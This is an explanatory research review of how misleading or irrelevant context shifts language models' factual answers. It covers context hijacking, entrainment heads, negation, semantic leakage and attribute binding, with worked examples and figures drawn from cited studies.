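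The true update has the same form as the false sentence about Poland. To tell them apart, a model needs other evidence, such as a date, a trustworthy source, or knowledge of which facts tend to change. Models seem to make poor use of that knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments in which altered context shifted answers about permanent facts more easily than answers about facts that change over time, which are the ones most likely to need updating through a prompt.

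Sometimes a model needs both sources in one conversation. Minder and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a newspaper opinion piece and then for criticisms of it. The summary should stick to the article, while the criticisms need knowledge from outside it.

Direct conflicts are also rarer in practice than in these experiments. Augenstein reports that artificial datasets make them seem more important than they are in the documents that search systems retrieve. Stored knowledge may also do little to distort a model's reading of a document when the task is only to restate it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that texts written from false data scored just 0.05 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 5, than texts written from true data.

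## A true sentence that mentions the wrong answer: "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago"

A true sentence that rules out a wrong answer can change a language model's answer, as a false statement can, even though it gives the model no reason to change. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, had several open models complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and all answered "Paris". When the prompt began with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2B answered "Chicago". The researchers call this *context hijacking*. They used stronger prompts on the other models, adding a sentence about the Chicago river for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2B and repeating the Eiffel Tower sentence eight times for LLaMA-2-7B.

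### "Do not think of Guam"

To test hijacking on a larger scale, Jiang and colleagues used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true answer and a false one. For the Eiffel Tower, the false answer is Guam. They measured the *efficacy score*, the share of prompts for which a model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one.

Their first scheme puts "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt, up to five times. A single copy clearly raised the efficacy score, and further copies raised it more. The second scheme uses sentences that fit the question, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam". This also raised the score for all four relations they tried (twin cities, native languages, sports and locations), and repetition raised it further.

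The efficacy score compares only two answers, so a model can count as hijacked while its output is some third place. The score also includes prompts for which the model already preferred the false answer, so only the rise above the score for the unmodified prompts is evidence of override. The sentences in the second scheme also aren't all true. For example, "Anatole France cannot speak English" does not follow from his native language being French. This last problem matters less because "Do not think of Guam" makes no claim about the Eiffel Tower and still works.

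Telling a model not to think of the *right* answer helps it give that answer. "Do not think of Paris" lowered the efficacy score, so the models were responding more to which word appeared than to the sentence's meaning.

Mentioning a word related to an answer can also push a model towards that answer. For prompts about the languages people speak, Jiang and colleagues replaced the language with the name of a country, such as "France" for "French". Mentioning the country still pushed the models towards the matching language, whether that language was right or wrong. A mechanism that only copies words from the prompt would make "France" more likely, but not "French". However, the test covers only one relation, and "France" and "French" look alike. A pair such as "Brazil" and "Portuguese" would be a cleaner test.

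### Recall as associative memory

Jiang and colleagues suggest that these models recall facts somewhat like an *associative memory*, which retrieves an item from partial clues. In "The capital of France is", both "capital" and "France" are clues to "Paris". If the model simply adds up clues, enough clues to Chicago can outweigh those to Paris, even in a sentence that rules Chicago out.

They made this idea precise with an artificial task called *latent concept association*. Each word has m hidden yes-or-no features, which can be written as a string of m bits. Every possible string belongs to exactly one word, so there are 2^m words. The task begins with a secret answer y. A random process generates context words that resemble y, and the network has to work out y from them. Without added noise, the probability of drawing a word t is

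p(t | y) = exp(−D(t, y) / β) / Z

Here D(t, y) is the *Hamming distance*, the number of features on which t and y differ. The constant β sets how quickly the probability falls with distance, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Words that share more features with the answer appear more often, but the answer itself never appears.

A transformer with a single attention layer can solve this task in two steps. First, attention gathers the evidence. In the network that Jiang and colleagues analysed, it gives every context word equal weight, which amounts to counting how often each word occurs. Then the *value matrix*, a grid of weights that transforms what the attention head has read, maps those counts to answers:

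score(y) = Σ α(t), summed over all words t with D(t, y) = 1

The term α(t) is the share of the context that consists of word t. An answer's score is therefore the share of context words that differ from it in exactly one feature. They proved that with at least three features and no noise, this network's error rate approaches zero as the context gets longer.

The following invented example uses three yes-or-no features: whether a word names a city, whether it is associated with France, and whether it is associated with America. The possible combinations give eight words.

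| Word | City | French | American | Adds to the score of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 0 | city, France, New Orleans |
| Chicago | 1 | 0 | 1 | city, America, New Orleans |
| New Orleans | 1 | 1 | 1 | Paris, Chicago, Louisiana |
| Louisiana | 0 | 1 | 1 | France, America, New Orleans |
| France | 0 | 1 | 0 | Paris, Louisiana, the |
| America | 0 | 0 | 1 | Chicago, Louisiana, the |
| city | 1 | 0 | 0 | Paris, Chicago, the |
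| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | city, France, America |

Suppose the context contains "France" once, "city" twice and "New Orleans" twice. All five words are one feature away from "Paris", so "Paris" scores 5/5. "Chicago" scores 4/5 because every word except "France" supports it. No other word scores above 3/5, so the network answers "Paris".

Adding "America" twice lowers "Paris" to 5/7 and raises "Chicago" to 6/7, so the answer changes to "Chicago" even though "Chicago" never appeared. This is a small-scale version of the "France" for "French" result.

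But if we add "Chicago" twice instead of "America", "Chicago" adds nothing to its own score, because a word is zero features away from itself, not one. "Paris" then wins by 5/7 to 4/7. The theory explains why related words can hijack a model, but in this form it cannot reproduce the Eiffel Tower example, where the prompt contains the wrong answer itself. In a deeper network, "Chicago" might first pick up features such as "American" and "city" through the enrichment that Geva and colleagues described, and these could then support "Chicago" as the answer. A one-layer network cannot perform that extra step.

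The theory also ignores word order, so it treats "not" like any other word, and it leaves out the residual stream. It doesn't distinguish the subject of the question from the surrounding text, so it has no equivalent of a well-stored fact about one particular tower. Jiang and colleagues say only that it partly explains hijacking. Within these limits, their experiments on small trained networks support it. Replacing a trained value matrix with the one from the formula reduced accuracy only slightly, and mixing in words drawn for a second answer gradually moved the predictions towards that answer.

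### Contextual entrainment

A simpler explanation is contextual entrainment, the boost a word gets merely from appearing in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Llama See, Llama Do* and measured it by comparing a token's logit with and without a context that contains the token. They tested GPT-2 XL and four LLaMA models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The contexts were true or false statements about another subject, facts about an unrelated topic, or single random words such as "Promotion".

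In every model, all of these contexts raised the logits of the words they contained. The words typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the context could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. This happened even with random words, so entrainment occurs regardless of meaning, though meaning affects its size. For example, before a question about Greece's continent, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" has a stronger effect than the true statement "Japan is in Asia".

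*Induction heads*, the best-known copying mechanism in transformers, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it. Entrainment doesn't need the current word to have appeared before. This matters for interpreting the hijacking experiments, because "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam. The Eiffel Tower is in" repeats the word "in", and an induction head would continue with "Guam". "Do not think of Guam" doesn't contain "in", so it is better evidence that mentioning Guam is enough to hijack the answer.

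Even strong entrainment can leave the model's answer unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, a distracting sentence about another country's capital raised the wrong capital's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 on average, which would multiply its odds by about 70 if nothing else changed. Its average rank rose from about 1,757th to 38th. But the right capital's logit also rose, from 19.51 to 20.68, so its lead shrank only from 10.8 points to 7.7, and its average rank stayed at 1.00.

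### Which heads produce entrainment

Niu and colleagues attached a trainable on-off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to increase the right answer's lead over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capitals, this selected 36 heads. With these *entrainment heads* off, the distracting sentence raised the wrong capital's logit only from 7.87 to 8.01. Accuracy on few-shot tasks such as translation and spelling correction fell by at most about 3 percentage points.

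Other relations had different sets of 30 to 110 entrainment heads, about 3 to 11% of the total. Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, though they noticed some overlap between the sets.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined that overlap in the same model, using 19 relations. In a typical prompt, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" comes before a question about the capital of China. They selected the 80 most important heads for each relation, and another 80 from a mixture of relations. They then turned each set off and measured how much of the lost lead the model regained. A recovery of 1 means the model regained exactly the lead it had lost because of the distracting sentence.

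The mixed set achieved an average recovery of 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for sets tailored to each relation. On average, 33 of its 80 heads also appeared in a given tailored set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Heads that the tailored searches rarely selected achieved only 0.08. Most of the effect therefore comes from heads shared across relations. However, each tailored set worked best on its own relation and slightly better on related relations than on unrelated ones.

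A recovery above 1 means that turning off the heads helps the right answer more than the distracting sentence hurt it, so these heads probably do something besides respond to distractors. Zheng and Shi counted only prompts where the distracting sentence lowered the right answer's score by at least half a logit, about three quarters of those they tested. The main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

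Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, had found a shared core of heads a few months earlier by a different method. They measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence from the prompt, averaging the change in log-probability over the sentence's tokens. In each of six models, they ran a separate search for heads for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches selected. These shared heads made up 2 to 4% of each model's heads.

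| Heads turned off | Average entrainment | Change in accuracy without a distracting context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – |
| Random heads, same number as the shared set | 2.01 | −4.1 points |
| Heads specific to each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | −2.3 points |

Turning off the shared heads roughly halves entrainment and does little damage, while removing almost all of it requires turning off relation-specific heads, which does more damage. However, Liu and Chu may not be measuring quite the same thing as Niu and colleagues. They scored each token of the sentence after giving the model the tokens before it, which provides the repetition that induction heads rely on, so some of what they call entrainment is probably ordinary induction.

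Entrainment heads do not account for every kind of distraction. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) ranks the heads through which unrelated sentences interfere with an answer and reports that none of the top twenty is in the entrainment set.

### Copying or association?

Entrainment, unlike the associative-memory theory, explains why a random word becomes more likely after it appears in the prompt. But entrainment doesn't explain why "France" makes "French" more likely.

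An early experiment fits both accounts, although it seems to favour association. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) put a misleading word before a fill-in-the-blank sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and the older model BERT filled in "talk". They used only facts that BERT's larger version had answered correctly. In their largest group, of about 7,000 facts, the model failed 22% of the time after a random word and 60% of the time after a plausible rival to the right answer. For a sentence about where Munich is located, "Dinosaurs?" was a random word and "Prussia?" a plausible rival. But they had chosen the rivals from answers the model already ranked highly. Those answers needed a smaller boost to rank first, so the same amount of copying could produce both results.

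Better evidence comes from Niu and colleagues, who gave Llama-3.1-8B the false sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" ranked second and "Moscow" fourth, although "Berlin" appears nowhere in the prompt. Copying can account for "Moscow", but the model must have supplied "Berlin" from what it had stored about Germany or capitals. Turning off the 36 entrainment heads pushed "Berlin" down to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th, so the same heads seem to raise the ranking of both words.

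This is only one prompt, but together with the "France" result it suggests that a word in the context raises its own logit and the logits of associated words, with probably a larger increase for the word itself. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, both copying and association would raise the logit of "Chicago", and no published experiment separates the two effects. An experiment could do so by comparing the logit of "Portuguese" after "Do not think of Portuguese", "Do not think of Brazil" and "Do not think of" followed by a random word.

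Liu and Chu found that putting an opinion statement in the prompt also raised the probability of other opinion statements that the prompt did not contain. This effect grew with model size in all four families they compared, from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest, while the tendency to repeat the original statement declined. Association may therefore explain more of the problem in large models than in small ones.

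### What "not" does

Neither account includes a role for the word "not", which seems to have little effect in the weakest models, as with Pythia-160M and London. It does affect more capable models. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) compares how easily one can detect a concept in a model's internal vectors after different prompts. The concept is easiest to detect after a plain mention, harder after an instruction to suppress it, and far harder still when the prompt doesn't mention it.

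Some research goes further and reports a rebound, in which forbidding a word makes it more likely to appear. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models with prompts of the form "do not mention X", followed by filler text of varying length. In most models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a very long filler. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or no rebound. But ordinary entrainment could produce the same pattern, because the word had just appeared in the prompt. The paper's other comparison has the same weakness, since its neutral prompt leaves out the whole instruction, including the word. Showing that the prohibition itself backfires would require comparing "do not mention X" with "mention X".

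The evidence is clearer when the negation is inside the question. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the logits of one right and one wrong answer. The models preferred the right answer in only 45 to 58% of cases, about what guessing would give, compared with 92 to 97% when the prompt had no "not". Adding "not" moved the logits in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often too little to make the right answer score higher.

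This happens partly because attention heads in the later layers promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". Since "frog" never appears in the prompt, this failure comes from association rather than copying. When Zhou and colleagues blocked the later attention layers from attending to the rest of the prompt, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These results use the best starting layer for each model, so they somewhat overstate the benefit. In their middle layers, both models also build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid".

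*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives suppression a larger role. It identifies attention heads and MLP neurons that suppress the original answer, for example "Madrid", while promoting a favoured alternative such as "Paris". If the suppression is too weak, the model repeats the original answer. Both accounts describe negation competing with a strong association. That would fit the Eiffel Tower example too, but neither study tested a negated sentence placed *before* an ordinary question.

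### Larger and newer models

Larger models in the GPT-2 family are harder to mislead with a true sentence that mentions the wrong answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, repeated "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before asking for his best sport. The answer changed from "tennis" to "basketball" after 2 copies of the sentence in the 12-layer model, 8 in the 24-layer model and 11 in the 36-layer model. The same trend held, with the 48-layer model included, in averages over several hundred examples for each of four relations. These averages leave out every example in which the answer never changed, so they understate how robust the models are.

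Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the trend to depth. In their theory, the network treats the context as examples to learn from, and each layer makes one small correction. With more layers, the corrections are finer and misleading examples disturb them less. But the larger GPT-2 models also have wider layers and more parameters, so the experiment with real models cannot show that depth is the cause.

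Entrainment does not simply shrink as models grow either. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured it in seven Cerebras-GPT models and fitted a power law, E(N) = a × N^b, where E is entrainment and N is the number of parameters. If b is negative, entrainment decreases with size.

| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | b |
|---|---|
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 |
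| "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.13 |
| "The water is warm." | +0.09 |
| "Calculator." | +0.22 |

From the smallest model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia models showed the same two trends. A negated mention doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It is meaningful and relevant, which suggests that its boost also shrinks as models get larger, but nobody has fitted a curve for negated mentions.

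Liu and Chu tested 26 models from seven newer families and also found a decline with size for most contexts, though a modest one. In Qwen3, sentence-level entrainment fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. But for false statements about the subject of the question, it rose slightly with size, the opposite of what Kukreja and colleagues found. These results may not contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and measures, and repeating a whole sentence is different from favouring one word.

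There seems to be no published rerun of the 2024 hijacking prompts on the strongest current models. Jiang and colleagues suspected that larger models would remain vulnerable but be harder to exploit, and later evidence mostly supports this. One sentence about Chicago probably wouldn't make a frontier model misplace the Eiffel Tower, since even the larger GPT-2 models needed many repetitions. It might still cause errors on obscure facts, where the correct answer is only slightly more likely than the alternatives. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) includes a related test of commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, that counts how often irrelevant text turns a correct answer about a company into a wrong one. A similar count for negated mentions of the wrong answer, done separately for obscure and famous subjects, would show whether these models can still be hijacked.

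## A fact about something else: Honda and the language of a film

A sentence can change a language model's answer even if it mentions neither the subject of the question nor the wrong answer. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 correctly completes "The original language of A Secret was", a prompt about a French film, with "French". With "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" in front of the prompt, it answers "Japanese". The example comes from *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which tested about 106 million pairings of a question with an unrelated fact.

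The word "Japanese" never appears in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it. "Japanese" also doesn't look like "Honda", so this result is clearer evidence of association than the earlier one with "France" and "French".

### From a car to a language

Cheng and colleagues explain such errors by what they call *class-based generalisation*. The question sets a class of answers, here languages, and the things mentioned in the context have features. The Civic, for example, is a car model from Japan that dates from 1972. The class determines which of these features the model can use, since a country, unlike a year, points to a language. Combining "language" with "Japan" gives "Japanese". When the context doesn't interfere, the model combines "language" with a feature of the film, "France", to give "French".

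The same sentence about Honda would therefore push a question about a place towards "Japan". These are some of the other answers that changed, in models of up to 12 billion parameters:

| Sentence before the question | Question | Answer without it | Answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amilcare Ponchielli plays opera. | The original language of A Hunting Accident was | English | Italian |
| Council of States of Switzerland is a legal term in Switzerland. | (a sentence to complete with Alpha Island's continent) | Alpha | Europe |
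| Cologne Cathedral, which is named after Peter. | Montana borders with | Wyoming | Germany |
| Davie Fulton found employment in Ottawa. | Valiant Lady premiered on | September | CBC |

If the context contains a word of the right class, the model is more likely to just copy it. After a sentence saying that Dominique Sanda's mother tongue is French, the model gave "French" as the original language of *Puss in Boots*. Contextual entrainment alone could produce that answer, so the examples without a word to copy are more informative.

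### Small losses in accuracy, large changes in answers

The questions came from ParaRel, a collection of facts covering 39 relations such as birthplace, employer and official language. Cheng and colleagues put 3,900 sentences, about 100 from each relation, before each of 27,600 questions. They used base models and took the highest-scoring token that began with a capital letter as the model's answer.

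The added sentence lowered accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1% in Llama-3, from 38.2% to 35.3% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 28.0% in Pythia-6.9B. But it changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers, 48.0% of Mistral's and 57.1% of Pythia's. The drop in accuracy doesn't reflect most of these changes because some wrong answers became right and many became a different wrong answer.

A change can be an override only if the original answer was right, which was true of 30% of the changes in Llama-3. Another 19% went from wrong to right, and the remaining 51% went from one wrong answer to another. Among the examples above, only the one about Montana clearly replaces a right answer. *A Hunting Accident* is a Soviet film in Russian, so "English" was already wrong, and "Alpha" is not a continent. "September" shows that the model had interpreted "premiered on" as asking for a date, so the sentence about Ottawa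 changed how the model interpreted an ambiguous question.

The next table, calculated from the paper's breakdown of right and wrong answers, separates the two groups.

| Model | Right without the added sentence | Share of those that became wrong | Share of initially wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 24% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 23% | 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30.9% | 27% | 70% |

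Answers that were wrong to begin with changed two to three times as often as right ones, as one would expect if a stored fact favors the right answer. Still, a single irrelevant sentence made each model miss about a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly, far more than the drop in accuracy suggests.

That quarter is probably too high as an estimate of override. A model that answers "English" for most films will often be right by luck, and context can change a correct guess as easily as a wrong one. Each question also had only one wording, and the test included no neutral sentence for comparison, so some of the changes may come from adding any text at all. An error in the other direction is also possible, because the model may have stored some of the facts it got wrong but failed to recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found in other models.

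### How many changes fit the pattern

To find answers that came from the context, Cheng and colleagues looked for *context-based candidates*, which are tokens that rank in the model's top three with the added sentence but outside its top ten without it. Llama-3's actual answer was such a token in about 25% of prompts. This definition can miss answers that the context changed. If the sentence about Honda moved "Japanese" from eighth place to first, "Japanese" would not count.

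They then annotated 500 of these candidates by hand and found that 81.6% reflected an identifiable feature of the context, 84.4% belonged to the class the question asked for, and 71.0% did both. After "Lee Jong-hyun plays the guitar", a question about a continent produced "South" and "Korea", which reflect the context but are not continents. After "Samuil Marshak passed away at Moscow", a question about Jean Metcalfe's employer produced "BBC", which is an employer but has no connection to the context.

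If using the context and fitting the class were unrelated, about 69% of the candidates would still do both (0.816 × 0.844), so the 71% can be explained without a separate step that combines them. It fits the additive picture, in which the question raises all languages, the context raises everything Japanese, and "Japanese" is raised by both. The annotators also had to judge which features a model *could* have used, and their lists were generous. For a sentence about Hanoi and Bangkok, the acceptable languages included English, French and Chinese as well as Vietnamese and Thai.

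A statistical test avoids that problem. For each class of answer, Cheng and colleagues paired 100 contexts with 100 questions and calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between a context C and its associated answer A:

PMI(C, A) = log [ P(C, A) / (P(C) × P(A)) ]

A value of zero would mean that "Japanese" was no more common after the Honda sentence than after any other. The average was 3.9 in Llama-3 and almost the same in the other two models. Even if the logarithm is to base 2, the cautious reading, the associated answer was typically about 15 times as common after its own context as overall.

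### Two routes to the final position

Llama-3's intermediate layers show the type of answer before the answer itself. Cheng and colleagues applied the model's final scoring step to the vector at the last position in each of its 32 layers. For a question about the Dutch film *Tow Truck Pluck*, preceded by the sentence about Honda, "languages" was usually the top word from layer 16 to layer 19. "English" replaced it between layers 20 and 24, and "Japanese" became the top word only after the last MLP layer.

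Class words scored about the same with and without the added sentence, so the context seems to supply the feature and not the class. But the question itself contains the word "language", so entrainment could account for some of the high score for "languages". Agarwal's patching results are better evidence that the class comes first, because in them the relation begins to determine the output well before the subject does.

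To trace where "Japanese" comes from, they used a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the words "Honda Civic" and "Honda", then restored one internal vector at a time and measured how far this moved the model from "French" back towards "Japanese". They did this for 1,000 prompts where the model had ranked the context's answer higher and 1,000 where it had ranked the question's own answer higher. They traced "French" the same way, adding noise to the film's name instead.

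The two maps show two routes, which Cheng and colleagues call the *context circuit* and the *query circuit*. Information about the film begins to reach the final position around layer 8, and information about Honda from layer 17. Both routes were active in both groups of prompts, and the outcome depended on their relative strength. The strongest effects were 2.28 for the context and 1.10 for the question in prompts where the context determined the answer, and 1.25 and 1.37, respectively, where the question did. These effects are differences in log-probability, so 2.28 is roughly a tenfold change in the odds.

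These maps also bear on whether context outweighs a stored fact or stops the model from retrieving it. In the prompts where the model followed the context, restoring the vector at the film's name barely helped "Japanese" (an effect of at most 0.10). Little of the information about Honda therefore seems to travel through that vector. The query circuit also looked the same with and without the added sentence, so the context here appears to outweigh the fact without disrupting its retrieval. Paraselli and colleagues found the opposite for false statements, which weakened enrichment at the entity's name. This may be because the false statements were about the entity in the question, while the sentence about Honda was not, but the two studies also used different models.

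### Blocking the context

If the context circuit produces "Japanese", cutting it should bring back "French". Cheng and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the added sentence in layer 17 of Llama-3, where information about the context first arrives, and in layer 24, where most of it arrives. Of the 1,000 answers that had followed the context, 465 changed to answers based on the question. The figures were 437 for Mistral and 470 for Pythia.

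| Llama-3, prompts where the context had won | Probability of the context's answer | Probability of the question's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Layers 17 and 24 blocked | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| Two random layers blocked | 21.0% | 10.8% |

The paper's introduction attributes the flips to key attention heads, but the experiment blocked every head in the two layers, so it cannot show which heads matter. A flip only means that the model returned to an answer it already favoured without the context, and that answer was often wrong. All 1,000 prompts tested had at least one answer of this kind among the top three. A flip would presumably be harder in the roughly 10% of prompts that were left out because the context had filled all three places.

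The reverse test had a weaker effect. In prompts where Llama-3 had given the question's answer, blocking the question instead of the context flipped 225 of 1,000 answers. Blocking two lower layers reduced the probability of the question's answer slightly more than blocking layers 17 and 24 did. Layers 17 and 24 therefore seem to matter for bringing in the context's answer but to have no special role in recalling the fact.

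The problem was almost as common in larger models. The context's answer prevailed in 23.8% of prompts in Llama-3 70B, compared with about 25% in Llama-3 8B, and in 32.4% in Pythia-12B, compared with 33.5% in Pythia-6.9B. Rewording the questions gave 23.6% in Llama-3 8B. These figures do not separate known answers from guesses, so they don't show whether context overrides fewer stored facts in the larger models.

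### Semantic leakage

The same kind of association appears when there is no fact to recall. Given "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named this effect *semantic leakage*, in which a concept in the prompt influences the output more than the prompt's meaning justifies. In other examples, the output says that a man who likes koalas has eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food, and that someone who watches a flamenco concert has paella for dinner.

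Their measure, the *Leak-Rate*, compares two answers from the same model, one to "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" and one to "His favorite food is". Software that turns text into vectors then measures how similar each answer is to "koalas". Each pair scores

- 1 if the answer with the cue is more similar to the concept,
- 0.5 if the two are equally similar,
- 0 if the answer without the cue is more similar.

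The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage, and 50% means no leakage. All 13 GPT and Llama models scored above 50% on 109 prompts. GPT-4o scored 70.4, 76.9 or 85.0%, depending on the software. The Leak-Rate is not the share of answers that leaked. If a model leaked on some prompts and the rest were coin tosses, a score of 76.9% would mean leakage on about 54% of the prompts.

Human judges who did not know the purpose of the test found somewhat less leakage than the software did. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B, their average was 66.7%, compared with 71.2 to 77.3% from the software. Instruction-tuned models generally leaked more than their base versions. Gonen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones, and that a nearby concept is an easy way to make an answer specific.

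A model can get a low leakage score because it responds little to the prompt. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models and found that the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, tended to leak least, but it often gave the same continuation whatever the prompt had mentioned. In one template, it wrote that a woman saw a tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. The metric can also overcount leakage. After "The house was painted green", the continuation "She saw a green house" counts as leakage, although it may refer to the same house.

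Because the model has stored nothing about an unnamed "he", all of this is gap filling, and no answer about his job is right or wrong. One could also defend the model, since people's tastes are weak evidence about them, and the model might be exaggerating that evidence into a profile of one person.

### From Henry to Michael

Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that defence by giving the trait to a different person. They wrote 246 prompts in three versions. The first uses pronouns, as before. The second repeats one name, as in "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is". The third changes the person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is".

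If the model were only building a profile of Henry, the last version should not leak. All nine models still scored above 50%, and four of them leaked more when the person changed. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Since the Leak-Rate measures only the direction of each change, the pull on Michael could be weaker than the pull on Henry even when the scores are similar.

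To measure the size of the effect, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 124 things that have a stereotyped gender. They asked for the likely gender of an unspecified person who either engaged with one of these things or merely came across it, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store" and "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". For things associated with women, merely coming across them raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124, mere encounters produced 73% of the shift that engagement did.

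They found nearly the same effect in the next-word probabilities of four base models. Active engagement multiplied the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by about 2.2 on average, while a mere encounter multiplied them by about 1.9. Some encounters do carry a little real information. For example, online advertisements target particular audiences, and one template mentions "a friend working as" a nurse or a soldier. That would justify a small shift, but hardly one almost as large as the shift for people who do the activity themselves.

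Telling a model to avoid a concept does not fully keep that concept out of its output. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, such instructions removed most explicit mentions of the concept, but the outputs were still closer to it in meaning than outputs from prompts that had never mentioned it.

### Keeping each attribute with its owner

Michael's prompt doesn't include his food, so it has no information to counter the mention of koalas. A model can also attach the wrong attribute to someone when the right one is in the prompt. To answer correctly from "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it has to match each person with the right food, which researchers call *binding*.

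Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models do this in three ways at once. Suppose the question is what Ann loves. A *positional* mechanism retrieves the food from the second clause because Ann is in that clause. A *lexical* mechanism retrieves the food linked to the word "Ann". A *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to "pie" that the model set up earlier.

They separated the three by patching. One prompt listed Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ended with a question about Tim. Another listed Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ended with a question about Ann. They copied the final position's vector from the prompt about Ann into the prompt about Tim. The answer would then be jam if the vector meant "second clause", ale if it meant "Ann", and pie if it pointed to "pie".

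In lists of 20 clauses, each linking three items instead of two, position alone decided the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, position explained only about 20% of the results in a small Gemma model, and the positional signal spread to neighbouring clauses. The other two mechanisms partly compensated. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A long list of people and their employers is therefore a riskier prompt than a pair of sentences, particularly for the people in the middle.

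When binding fails, the model's internal vector often still contains the right attribute. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters a list of eight entities, each with a task, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one entity. They trained a simple classifier to read the right task from that vector. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, the classifier found the right task in an average of about 32% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random from the eight listed tasks.

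Pushing the vector towards the classifier's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points. It also made between 3 and 36% of previously correct answers wrong, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate model on the original list, had little room to improve because it was already right 97.9% of the time.

### Names beside groups, employers and events

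Most real prompts mention people and things other than the subject. A question about one engineer may follow a press release from a company where someone else works, and a question about a witness may follow a news report describing the suspects. The surrounding text then contains several candidate answers to a question about the subject's employer, nationality or religion.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, such a feature affected an answer about an unrelated person. After "David Hatch, who is employed by BBC", Llama-3 70B answered that the writer Rudolf Lothar had died in "London". London is a plausible answer, so a reader who didn't know where Lothar died would have no reason to suspect that it came from Hatch's employer.

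The risk is probably greatest for little-known people, about whom the model has stored only a weak fact or none. It is also harder to tell an error from a sensible inference about these people. A name on a staff list in the prompt is good evidence of the person's employer. A name in the same paragraph as a company is much weaker evidence, and which animals Henry likes is no evidence about Michael.

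Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to repeat the Henry and Michael experiment with real people the model can already answer questions about. Cheng and colleagues tested stored facts but did not single out prompts about two people. Chen and colleagues used prompts about two people but did not test stored facts.

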